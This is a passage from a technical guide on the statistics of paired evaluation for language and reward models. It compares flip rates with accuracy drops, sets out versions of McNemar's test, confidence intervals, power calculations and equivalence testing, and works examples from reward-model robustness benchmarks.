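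Pairing tends to help less when comparing two different models, because their errors overlap less. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. (Kotawala treats the unpaired formula as Miller's method, but Miller gives both and recommends the paired one.) *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions. Pairing reduced the standard error from 1.57 to 1.28 points, but 5 of the 15 differences were significant with or without it.

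If the two variances are equal, the ratio is one minus the correlation between the two sets of results. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that pairing removes a third of the variance, but Miller's formula gives half.

Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from comparisons of many language models, is that the paired standard error roughly equals the standard error of a single model's accuracy. For 400 items at 90% accuracy, that is 1.5 points, midway between Model A's 1.1 and Model B's 1.9. Using the rule amounts to assuming a flip rate of $p(1-p)$, here 9%. A mild perturbation of one model's inputs may well cause fewer flips, so the rule is only a stopgap for when nobody has counted the flips.

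Later steps in the analysis must also keep each item paired with its perturbed version. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of language models on altered French text, computes its intervals with a bootstrap. Each of the 10,000 redraws keeps an original item together with its lightly and heavily altered versions, and with any items that share its source. Redrawing the originals and the altered versions separately would discard the covariance and give the unpaired error. If a filter removes the perturbed version of an item, the analyst must also remove the original from the comparison.

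### The drop and the flip rate answer different questions

The drop, $(b-c)/n$, measures the net loss of accuracy after a perturbation. The flip rate, $(b+c)/n$, measures how often the perturbation changes the model's preference. Gains cancel losses in the drop but not in the flip rate, so a model can have no drop and many flips. The judge that always picks the first response is the extreme case, with a drop of 0 and a flip rate of 100%.

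Such cancellation is common in tests of language models. Singh collected 1,707 benchmark comparisons between an original model and a compressed one. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right. In a separate experiment, Singh compressed one model by two methods and gave both versions the same 1,000 mathematics problems, repeating this with five different samples of calibration data. On average, 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the first version and 8.5% only by the second, so their average accuracies differed by 0.6 points.

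Perturbing the input has similar effects. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of exam questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark was unchanged to the nearest tenth of a point. But its chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points, and it fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that accuracy on paraphrased questions also often stayed stable because gains and losses offset each other.

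Zhang and colleagues also found that different models changed on different questions; on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. This suggests a rough way to check the labels of preference pairs. If a perturbation makes a label wrong, accurate models should tend to flip on that item together, so items that flip for many models are the first to inspect by hand.

A language model that samples its answers sometimes changes its answer even when the input stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 20 answers per question both with and without the made-up words, estimated how much change repeated sampling alone would produce, and subtracted it to get the 4.3 points. A reward model that always gives the same input the same score needs no such correction, because the perturbation causes every flip. In a multiple-choice test, a model can also switch from one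 wrong answer to another without changing its accuracy. A preference pair has only two responses, so any change of preference either lowers or raises accuracy (ties aside), and the flip rate counts every such change.

In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues treat a model as robust if its preference stays the same, so a perfectly robust model has a flip rate of zero. But they report the drop in accuracy, so Models A and B would have identical entries in their table even though Model B's preference flips three times as often. They describe their accuracy results as a "lower bound" on the impact of brittleness because scores can shift a great deal without much loss of accuracy. The drop is also a lower bound in a stricter sense, since the flip rate can never be smaller than the drop.

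Some studies report a third quantity. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* perturbs only pairs that the model first got right, and reports the share that reverse. This selection rules out gains, so the result is $b/(a+b)$. It would be 16 of 360, or 4.4%, for Model A and 36 of 360, or 10%, for Model B, though accuracy on the full test set falls by 3 points for both. This reversal rate is a legitimate measure of fragility, but it always makes a perturbation look at least as harmful as the accuracy drop on the full set does, and usually more harmful, so the two should be reported in separate columns.

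### When a paper gives only two accuracies

Most readers never see $b$ and $c$. Two accuracies still put limits on the flip rate, because the four counts have to add up. The flip rate equals $p_1 + p_2 - 2a/n$, so it depends on how many items the model got right both times. That share can't exceed the smaller of the two accuracies. It also can't be below zero or below $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, since two large groups of items must overlap. Therefore

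$$|p_1 - p_2| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; \min(p_1 + p_2,\; 2 - p_1 - p_2)$$

For a fall from 90% to 87% the flip rate is between 3% and 23%.

Wu and colleagues report that extra spaces around punctuation lowered the accuracy of one reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, from 0.91 to 0.90 on the roughly 2,000 items that contain no code. Taking these figures at face value, the flip rate is between 1% and 19%:

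| | Fewest possible flips | Most possible flips |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 20 | 200 |
| Gains | 0 | 180 |
| Standard error | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 95% interval for the drop | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.9 to 2.9 |

The drop is significant at the 0.05 level if at most 104 items (about 5%) flipped, but not if more did. The published numbers don't show how many flipped.

Large drops don't have this difficulty. Paraphrasing lowered the same model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.76, so the flip rate can't be above 34%. Even with only 1,000 items, the standard error would be at most 1.8 points, and a 14-point drop is far larger than chance would explain. Readers can therefore check a reported drop by calculating the standard error with the highest possible flip rate. If the drop is still significant, the missing counts don't matter. The unpaired formula is not quite a safe substitute because it can underestimate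 the maximum standard error. In the punctuation example, it gives 0.93 points, while the maximum is 0.97.

Measuring accuracy separately for each category of items may not narrow the range of possible flip rates much. In the image data of Wei and colleagues, accuracies for each class of object narrowed the range by 40 to 60%, but those classes had only two to five images each, and for many of them only one flip rate was possible. A reward benchmark typically has a few large categories. If accuracy is above 50% in all of them, both before and after the perturbation, the upper limit on the flip rate does not change. The lower limit rises only if accuracy fell in some categories and rose in others.

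One further number is enough to settle the matter. Miller suggests publishing the correlation between the two sets of results, from which a reader can calculate the paired standard error:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2r\,SE_1SE_2}$$

Here $SE_1$ and $SE_2$ are the standard errors of the two accuracies and $r$ is the correlation. Readers can also use a paired standard error to work out the number of flips. If a paper reports a drop of 3 points on 400 items with a paired standard error of 1.93 points, there must have been 60 flips, made up of 36 losses and 24 gains.

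It is simpler to publish $b$ and $c$. Together with $n$, they give the drop, the flip rate and the paired standard error, and McNemar's test requires only $b$ and $c$. This adds two whole numbers for each model and perturbation, which the researcher can count from results already on file. Singh asks researchers to report the flip rate next to every accuracy difference and to release item-by-item results so that others can redo the analysis. For 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, Singh found no released item-by-item results on the tasks in question.

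## Tests and intervals for a paired drop

The numbers of losses and gains are enough to calculate a p-value. The usual method is McNemar's test, published in 1947. It compares the observed split between losses and gains with the splits that chance would produce if the two were equally likely.

### McNemar's test step by step

Items that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, add the same amount to both accuracies. They are no evidence for a drop or a rise, so the test leaves them out. If the perturbation does not change the model's true accuracy, each remaining item is like the toss of a fair coin, as likely to be a loss as a gain. With $m = b + c$ flips, the probability of exactly $k$ gains is

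$$f(k) = \binom{m}{k}\frac{1}{2^m}$$

Model A had 16 losses and 4 gains. The probability of four or fewer gains in 20 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0059. Four or fewer losses would have been just as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.012. Model B's accuracy also dropped 3 points, but it had 36 losses and 24 gains, and the same calculation with 60 tosses gives a p-value of 0.155.

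The p-value calculation does not use the total number of items. If Model A's 20 flips had come from 4,000 items instead of 400, the p-value would still be 0.012, but the drop would be 0.3 points rather than 3. Reports therefore need to give the drop and an interval alongside the p-value.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips add up to a change in accuracy, not how many flips there are. For the judge that always picks the first response, swapping the order in all 400 pairs produces 200 losses and 200 gains, so the p-value is 1.

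### Four versions of the test

The calculation above is the exact version. The oldest version replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a normal approximation:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Software usually reports $z^2$ and compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the same p-value. The denominator of $z$ is $n$ times the paired standard error without its small second term, which disappears when the true drop is zero. For Model A, $z$ is 2.68 and the p-value is 0.007.

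A third version applies a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between losses and gains before dividing. This brings the result close to that of the exact test, and Model A's p-value becomes 0.014.

The mid-p version starts from the exact p-value and subtracts $f(c)$, the probability of the observed split. In effect it counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail, while the exact test counts all of it. For Model A it gives 0.007. (If losses and gains are equal, the mid-p value is $1 - f(c)/2$.)

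### A case where the version matters

*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how the order of the answers affects language models used as judges. The study used 300 factuality items from RewardBench 2, in which the judge must pick the best of four responses. The baseline judge saw the responses once, in a fixed order. In the new method, the judge saw them in seven orders, and a formula combined its scores and rankings.

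With GPT-5.4 as the judge, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 91.3%, with 21 gains and 5 losses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 86.3% to 89.7%, with 17 gains and 7 losses. Huang and colleagues used the exact test, which gives 0.0025 for GPT-5.4 and 0.064 for Claude. For GPT-5.4, every version of the test gives a p-value well below 0.05. For Claude, the versions disagree:

| Version | Model A (16 losses, 4 gains) | Model B (36 losses, 24 gains) | Claude (7 losses, 17 gains) |
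|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.012 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Chi-square, corrected | 0.014 | 0.156 | 0.066 |
| Mid-p | 0.007 | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| Chi-square, uncorrected | 0.007 | 0.121 | 0.041 |

The tests disagree because 24 flips can split in only a few ways. A split of 18 to 6 has an exact p-value of 0.023, and the next one, 17 to 7, has 0.064. With 24 flips, the exact test at the 0.05 level therefore gives a false alarm only 2.3% of the time. Under the mid-p and uncorrected tests, 17 to 7 is also significant, so their false-alarm rate is 6.4%. But their rate is 3.5% with 23 flips and 4.3% with 25. Since the number of flips varies from one test set to the next, the tests should arguably be judged by their average rate.

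Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated this average for 9,595 scenarios. They combined 19 sample sizes, from 10 to 100 pairs, with 101 success rates and five strengths of association between the two results in a pair. In every scenario the true difference was zero, and instead of simulating data they added up the probabilities of all possible outcomes. At a nominal level of 5%, the false-alarm rates were:

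| Version | Average | Highest | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | none |
| Chi-square, corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none |
| Chi-square, uncorrected | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |

They advise against ever using the exact or corrected tests, because both miss too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p test, or the uncorrected one for researchers who can accept a false-alarm rate slightly above 5%. They also recommend a more complicated exact test that uses the unflipped pairs, but its results are very similar to mid-p. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to evaluating medical AI, also notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

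In *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, Fay (2020) gives an example with 9 flips in one direction and 2 in the other, where the p-value is 0.035 without the continuity correction and 0.070 with it. Fay treats this conflict as a reason to use the exact test, which gives 0.065. The exact test's advantage is that its false-alarm rate cannot exceed 5% for any number of flips. But missing a real drop is also a failure in a robustness study, so mid-p seems the better default.

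Users often accept their software's default version of the test without noticing. The standard function in R applies the continuity correction unless the user turns it off. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models. Its McNemar option uses the exact test below 25 flips and the corrected chi-square test above that. Fagerland and colleagues reject both versions.

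A researcher who tries all four versions and reports the smallest p-value will get too many false alarms, so they have to choose one version before looking at the data.

### The six-item rule

In the exact test, a net change of fewer than six items cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, however many items the test set contains. A given net change has the smallest p-value when every flip goes the same way, because flips in both directions add noise. With $k$ losses and no gains, the two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^k$, which is 0.0625 for five losses and 0.031 for six. Six items are 6 percentage points on a set of 100, 1.5 points on 400 and 0.2 points on the 2,985 items of RewardBench.

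The corrected chi-square test has the same minimum, while the mid-p test requires five items and the uncorrected chi-square test requires four. Four losses and no gains have an uncorrected p-value of 0.046, but four tosses of a fair coin come up all heads or all tails 12.5% of the time, so the uncorrected test is not trustworthy when so few items change.

In practice there are usually flips in both directions, and the net change has to be larger:

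| Flips | Smallest significant net change, exact test | The same for mid-p or uncorrected | Exact test, in points on 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 18 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 22 | 20 | 5.5 |

These are the smallest observed changes that count as significant. The true drop has to be larger still for a test to detect it reliably.

The rule is a quick check on published results. Huang and colleagues' figure for Claude averages three runs of their method. In a separate single run, the gain was 1.67 points, or five items, which is too few to be significant on any exact test. The smallest changes in *Reward Auditor* are a single item out of 157, even further below the minimum.

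### Intervals for the drop

The simple interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors. For Claude's gain of 3.3 points, it runs from 0.2 to 6.5 points. This interval is more informative than any of the four p-values because it shows that the gain could be trivial or large.

The simple interval fails when there are few flips. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated the coverage of ten kinds of paired interval in 9,100 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. The simple 95% interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst setting. The main problem is that when a test set has no flips, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero.

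The number of flips is a better guide than $n$ to whether the normal approximation is safe, because the simple interval can fail even with many items. Newcombe also tried 1,000 settings with 1,000 to 100,000 pairs but few flips, and the simple interval's coverage fell as low as 40%. If a perturbation flips an average of 0.5 items per test set, about 61% of test sets will contain no flips, whatever their size.

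Newcombe's own interval starts from the Wilson intervals for the two accuracies. Call them $l_1$ to $u_1$ before the perturbation and $l_2$ to $u_2$ after it. The limits for the drop are

$$\text{lower} = (p_1 - p_2) - \sqrt{(p_1-l_1)^2 - 2\phi(p_1-l_1)(u_2-p_2) + (u_2-p_2)^2}$$

$$\text{upper} = (p_1 - p_2) + \sqrt{(u_1-p_1)^2 - 2\phi(u_1-p_1)(p_2-l_2) + (p_2-l_2)^2}$$

Here $\phi$ is the correlation between the results before and after. Newcombe reduces it slightly when it is positive. The square roots have the same form as the paired standard error calculated from a correlation, but they use the distances to the Wilson limits instead of the two standard errors. Coverage averaged 97% and never fell below 90% in the 9,100 settings.

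Tango's interval, also from 1998, applies a test to every possible value of the drop and keeps the values that the test does not reject. For a possible drop $\delta$, as a proportion, the test statistic is

$$T(\delta) = \frac{b - c - n\delta}{\sqrt{n\,[\,2q + \delta(1-\delta)\,]}}$$

where $q$ is the probability of a gain that fits the data best if the true drop is $\delta$. Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give it as $q = (\sqrt{B^2 - 4AC} - B)/2A$, with $A = 2n$, $B = (2n - b + c)\delta - b - c$ and $C = -c\,\delta(1-\delta)$. The interval contains every $\delta$ for which $T$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

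At $\delta = 0$ the formula becomes $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$, the uncorrected McNemar statistic. Tango's interval therefore excludes zero exactly when the uncorrected test is significant, as *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* also points out. The simple and Newcombe intervals can occasionally disagree with the test.

There is also a shortcut by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary loss, one imaginary gain and two items to the data and then uses the simple formula. In percentage points, the four methods give:

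| Interval | Model A's drop | Claude's gain | No flips, 400 items, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple normal | 0.83 to 5.17 | 0.16 to 6.51 | 0 to 0 |
| Bonett–Price | 0.72 to 5.25 | 0.02 to 6.60 | −0.69 to 0.69 |
| Newcombe | 0.76 to 5.42 | 0.05 to 6.78 | −0.90 to 0.90 |
| Tango | 0.90 to 5.53 | 0.14 to 6.87 | −0.95 to 0.95 |

The choice of interval hardly matters with 20 or more flips. With no flips, the simple interval is useless, while the other three give a sensible range of up to a point either way. In between, the intervals can differ noticeably. *Paired contrasts*, the guide to an R package, compares ten intervals for a medical study of 21 children in which 8 results changed, 7 of them in the same direction. All ten exclude zero, but the limit nearest zero ranges from 1.3 to 5.2 points, and the simple interval gives the 5.2.

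The simulation studies that Erdoğan and Gülhan review disagree on which interval is best. Several favour Tango's, which also matches a standard test, so it is a reasonable default. All four intervals for Claude's gain exclude zero, although the exact test gives a p-value of 0.064. Reporting an exact test with one of these intervals can therefore produce results that seem to contradict each other, so researchers should choose the test and the interval together.

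### The bootstrap and the permutation test

A paired bootstrap draws 400 items with replacement from the 400-item test set, keeps each item's two results together, and computes the drop in accuracy. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the drops form the interval.

The bootstrap adds little for right-or-wrong results. Apart from simulation noise, the standard deviation of the resampled drops equals the paired standard error from the formula, so the bootstrap interval is close to the simple one and has the same weakness. Resampling can't produce a flip that isn't in the data, so with no flips the bootstrap interval is also a single point at zero. The bootstrap is more useful when the standard error has no simple formula, as with RewardBench's complicated average over categories.

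A sign-flip permutation test gives a p-value. Each item scores 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for no change. If the perturbation makes no difference to accuracy, losses and gains are equally likely. The test therefore flips each sign with probability one half, adds up the scores, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these totals at least as far from zero as the observed total.

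For right-or-wrong results, the permutation test is the exact McNemar test with some simulation noise, because zero differences stay zero and the signs of the others behave like coin tosses. It is therefore equally conservative, and the six-item rule still applies. The library that Chandrahas describes can report a permutation p-value next to a bootstrap interval. On Claude's 17 gains and 7 losses, the p-value would be about 0.064, while the interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 6.7 points. With only 1,000 resamples, the lower limit would sometimes be exactly zero. The two results disagree because they come from different approximations, not because of a bug.

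The minimum of six also applies when the units are training runs instead of items. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes comparing two methods over several random seeds with a sign-flip test on the per-seed differences. With three seeds, the signs have only eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six seeds. The procedure never found a significant improvement with three seeds, which Du presents as deliberate caution, but the test could not have found an improvement of any size.

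### Bayesian intervals for small test sets

Bowyer and colleagues, who warn against normal approximations on small test sets, also simulated paired comparisons. They drew two true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, along with a correlation that was usually positive. For each item, they drew two correlated normal numbers and counted each one above zero as a correct answer. They generated 200 test sets for each of 100 combinations of accuracies and correlation at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in all.

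On the small test sets, the simple paired interval and the bootstrap contained the true difference much less often than they should, while a Bayesian interval came close to its nominal coverage. But many of the simulated differences were far larger than a few points. When Bowyer and colleagues set the two accuracies equal, the simple and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. The case against the simple interval is therefore weaker for small drops, provided there are enough flips.

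Their Bayesian method starts with 10,000 random guesses at the two accuracies and the correlation. Each guess implies a probability for each of the four possible outcomes of an item: right both times, loss, gain and wrong both times. The weight of a guess is the probability of the observed counts if the guess were true:

$$w = \pi_a^{\,a}\,\pi_b^{\,b}\,\pi_c^{\,c}\,\pi_d^{\,d}$$

The computer then redraws the guesses in proportion to their weights, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The share of positive differences estimates the probability that accuracy really fell, which a p-value cannot provide.

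This recipe needs adjusting for mild perturbations. With Model A's data, only about ten of the 10,000 guesses would be close to both observed accuracies. To fit results as stable as Model A's, a guess also needs a correlation above 0.9, and only about 2% of guesses have one. On average, fewer than one guess would fit well, so the interval would be based on a few poor ones. The analyst would need millions of guesses. Bowyer and colleagues also consider an unpaired Bayesian interval a reasonable and easier alternative, but it would be about twice as wide for Model A.

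A simpler calculation, which Bowyer and colleagues use for the F1 score, avoids the problem. F1 also depends on four counts, and the calculation works just as well here. It adds 1 to each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, draws sets of four probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those parameters, and subtracts the gain probability from the loss probability for each draw. For Claude, the interval for the gain is about 0.1 to 6.6 points, and the probability that the method really improves accuracy is 97.8%. The remaining 2.2% is exactly half the mid-p value, so the mid-p value has a direct Bayesian meaning under this prior.

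### Why the test should be two-sided

A one-sided test counts only results in one direction, which halves the p-value. For Claude, the exact p-value falls from 0.064 to 0.032. A one-sided test for a drop fits the search for harm in robustness studies, but it cannot detect a rise in accuracy, which perturbations caused for several models in reWordBench.

Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), which compares ways of training small language models, calculates one-sided p-values in whichever direction the observed difference points. With a cut-off of 0.05, this gives a false alarm about 10% of the time when there is no real difference, because a chance difference in either direction can count as significant. A one-sided test is legitimate only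 if the researcher chooses the direction in advance and is willing to call even a large change the other way "not significant".

### How to score ties

So far every result has been right or wrong, but a judge can also produce a tie by giving both responses the same score. Ties are rare with a reward model whose scores have many decimals, but common with a judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10. They are also common when the researcher shows each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as ties.

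The scoring rule can create or hide a drop. Suppose a perturbation turns 20 of a judge's 400 results from right answers into ties and changes nothing else. The drop is 5 points if a tie counts as wrong, 2.5 points if it earns half credit, and zero if it counts as right. Excluding tied items would also hide most of the change, because it removes the items that the perturbation affected.

Half credit for a tie is usually the fairest rule, since a judge that can't tell two responses apart would be right half the time by guessing. Breaking ties at random gives the same accuracy on average but adds noise, because an item tied both before and after the perturbation will switch between right and wrong half the time. With half credit, an item's score can also change by half a point, so McNemar's test no longer applies, but the sign-flip test and the paired bootstrap still work.

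Huang and colleagues treated responses as tied if their scores were within half a point on a 100-point scale. These ties were so rare that the scoring rule could hardly have affected their results. Other researchers can check this for their own data by counting ties before and after the perturbation.

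## How small a drop a test set can detect or rule out

Suppose a perturbation lowers a reward model's accuracy by 3 points across the whole population of items. A researcher who tests it on 400 items may still miss the drop, because the sample may contain too few losses or too many gains by chance. A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a true drop of a given size. By the normal approximation, the power here is about 77% if 5% of the items flip, as they did for Model A, but only about 34% if 15% flip, as they did for Model B.

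### The minimum detectable drop

By convention, researchers aim for 80% power. The minimum detectable drop is the smallest true drop that gives a test that much power.

To be significant at the 5% level, an observed drop has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over many test sets, the observed drops would scatter around the true drop in a roughly normal distribution, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. That point has to coincide with the cut-off, so the true drop has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For a small drop, the standard error is close to the square root of the flip rate divided by $n$, which gives

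$$\text{minimum detectable drop} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\text{flip rate}}{n}}$$

In percentage points:

| Items | 5% flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,843 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 2,985 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The last row covers all of RewardBench, but many of the transformations in reWordBench apply to only part of it. Paraphrases and typos are not applied to mathematics and code, which leaves 1,554 items. At a 10% flip rate, the smallest detectable drop is then 2.2 points. It rises to about 4 points for the jailbreak prompts, which apply to 490 items, and the swap of answer formats, which applies to 447.

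The approximation works well even in small samples. With 164 items and a 10% flip rate, the exact McNemar test would detect a true drop of 6.9 points about 78% of the time. The formula assumes that items are independent, and the smallest detectable drop is usually larger if items share a prompt.

Turning the formula around gives the number of items that a study needs:

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{\text{flip rate}}{\text{drop}^2}$$

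Detecting a 2-point drop takes about 1,960 items if 10% of items flip, and 980 if 5% do. Detecting a 1-point drop takes four times as many. Even the full RewardBench can reliably detect a 1-point drop only if fewer than about 4% of items flip.

### Why it is not a significance threshold

The minimum detectable drop describes a test before anyone sees its result. With 500 items and a 10% flip rate, the minimum detectable drop is 4.0 points, but an observed drop of 3 points would be significant because the cut-off is 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 points. Dismissing the 3-point result as "below the minimum detectable drop" would be a mistake. The minimum detectable drop is larger than the cut-off because a true drop of exactly 2.8 points would produce a significant result only about half the time.

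*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) compared ways of choosing which frames of a long video to show a question-answering model. On 200 questions, one method beat evenly spaced frames by 3.5 points, with 22 questions gained and 15 lost. The minimum detectable difference is $2.8 \times \sqrt{37}/200$, or 8.5 points, while papers in the field typically claim gains of 1 to 5 points. With 37 flips, a net change of at least 13 questions (6.5 points) would have been significant on the exact test.

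Lin also had results for the full set of 900 questions, where the gain was 1.2 points (95% interval −1.7 to 4.1). Other small studies might have ranked the methods differently. In 35.8% of 20,000 random 200-question subsets of the 900, the method that was ahead on the full set came out behind.

Researchers can also calculate power after a study by treating the observed difference as the true one. The toolkit described in *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) offers a version of this that resamples the study's own results. But *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against calculating power this way because it only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, and a non-significant result always has less. Lin's calculation avoids this problem because it takes only the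 number of flips from the data, not the size of the difference.

### Guessing the flip rate beforehand

A researcher planning a study doesn't yet know the flip rate. The best way to estimate it is probably to run a pilot that perturbs 100 items, scores them, and counts the flips. The estimate will be rough. If 10 of the 100 flip, the Wilson interval for the flip rate is 5.5% to 17.4%, so detecting a 2-point drop could take about 1,100 to 3,400 items. A cautious researcher would plan for the upper part of that range.

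Without a pilot, earlier data can help. Card and colleagues obtained the predictions of ten strong language models on several test sets and fitted a formula for how often two models agree:

$$\text{agreement} = 0.41 + 0.58 \times \text{lower accuracy} - 0.47 \times \text{difference}$$

With accuracies of 90% and 87%, it predicts that about 9% to 10% of the items will differ, depending on how the coefficients are rounded. That is close to the 9% from Wang's rule of thumb, and both may be too high for a mild perturbation.

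If accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, at most 22% of the items can have flipped, and even in that worst case about 4,300 items would be enough to detect the drop.

Language models that sample their answers add another source of noise to the comparison, because their answers can change from run to run. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that answers often flip between two runs of an unchanged model. A pilot for such a judge should therefore use the same sampling settings as the main study.

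### How often test sets have been too small

Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that weak tests were common in language processing. They examined GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tests, and estimated the smallest improvement that each test set could detect with 80% power over the best model of the time. They compared this with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record:

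| Test set | Items | Minimum detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

On the three smallest sets, the typical claimed improvement was much smaller than the test could reliably detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated the results. They estimated that, of 57 claimed improvements, 46% had adequate power and about 51% would have been significant. These figures are approximate because they are based on predicted rather than observed agreement between the models. Card and colleagues suggested that it might be time to stop using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

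They also checked whether power analysis predicts which improvements will be significant. For 143 successive entries to the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, they estimated power from a separate validation set. Nineteen entries had at least 80% estimated power to show an improvement over the best earlier entry. Of those, 14 (74%) showed a significant improvement on the test set, compared with 3 of the other 124.

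### Why significant results from weak tests are too large

When power is low, studies that do find a significant difference also tend to overstate it. Card and colleagues simulated a 500-item test with a true difference of 2 points and a 10% flip rate. Power was about 25%, and the significant results overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average.

The exaggeration comes from the significance cut-off. An observed difference has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference of 2 points by at least 40%, and estimates close to 2 points are not significant. With 2,000 items, the cut-off is only 1.4 points and excludes few samples, so the power is nearly 80% and the exaggeration factor falls to 1.1.

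When the true difference is very small, even the direction of a significant result is unreliable. If the true drop is half a percentage point and each test set has 500 items with a 10% flip rate, only about 6% of test sets give a significant result, and roughly one in six of those results shows a rise in accuracy.

A reader who sees a barely significant 3-point drop on a few hundred items should expect a smaller drop on a larger test set. The overestimate is worse if the researcher tried many perturbations and highlighted the significant ones, because that selects the samples in which chance made the drop look larger.

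### The 164 Python problems

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that RewardBench, the benchmark they created, contains 164 Python problems. For one of the transformations in reWordBench, Wu and colleagues minified the code in these problems, using software to shorten variable names and remove unnecessary spaces without changing what the programs do.

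The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 0.93 to 0.91. Allowing for rounding, that is a net loss of three or four problems, too few to be significant on the exact test under the six-item rule. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 fell from 0.80 to 0.62, a net loss of about 29 problems. The paper doesn't give the number of flips, but if the model got 131 problems right before and 102 after, there were at most 62 losses and 33 gains. Even in that case the exact p-value is about 0.004, so the 18-point drop is significant however many problems flipped.

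The other eight models can be sorted in the same way:

| Change in accuracy after minification | Models | Exact test at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
| Between a 3-point rise and a 2-point drop | 6 | Cannot be significant |
| Drop of 7, 8, 9 or 18 points | 4 | Significant for any possible number of flips |

For the 7-point drop the p-value could be as high as 0.043, so that one only just qualifies.

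The data support the conclusion that minification harms four of the models, but not that it leaves the other six unaffected. Suppose the Skywork model that lost three or four problems went from 152 correct to 149. If as many problems flipped as those accuracies allow, the 95% interval runs from a rise of 4.4 points to a drop of 8.0. The true effect of minification on this model could therefore be as large as the effect observed on some of the models in the second group.

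### Testing a claim of no change

A non-significant drop is weak evidence of robustness, and it gets weaker as the test set gets smaller. If a perturbation truly lowers accuracy by 5 points and flips 10% of the items, the exact test on 50 items would detect the drop only about 6% of the time. If "no significant drop" counted as proof of robustness, a researcher could make almost any model look robust by testing it on fewer items.

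Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a tolerance, the largest drop that would still count as negligible. The null hypothesis is now that the true change is at least as large as the tolerance, and the data have to rule this out. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the true drop is smaller than the tolerance, and the other whether any rise is smaller than the tolerance. Both have to be significant:

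$$\frac{\text{tolerance} - \text{drop}}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{tolerance} + \text{drop}}{SE} > 1.645$$

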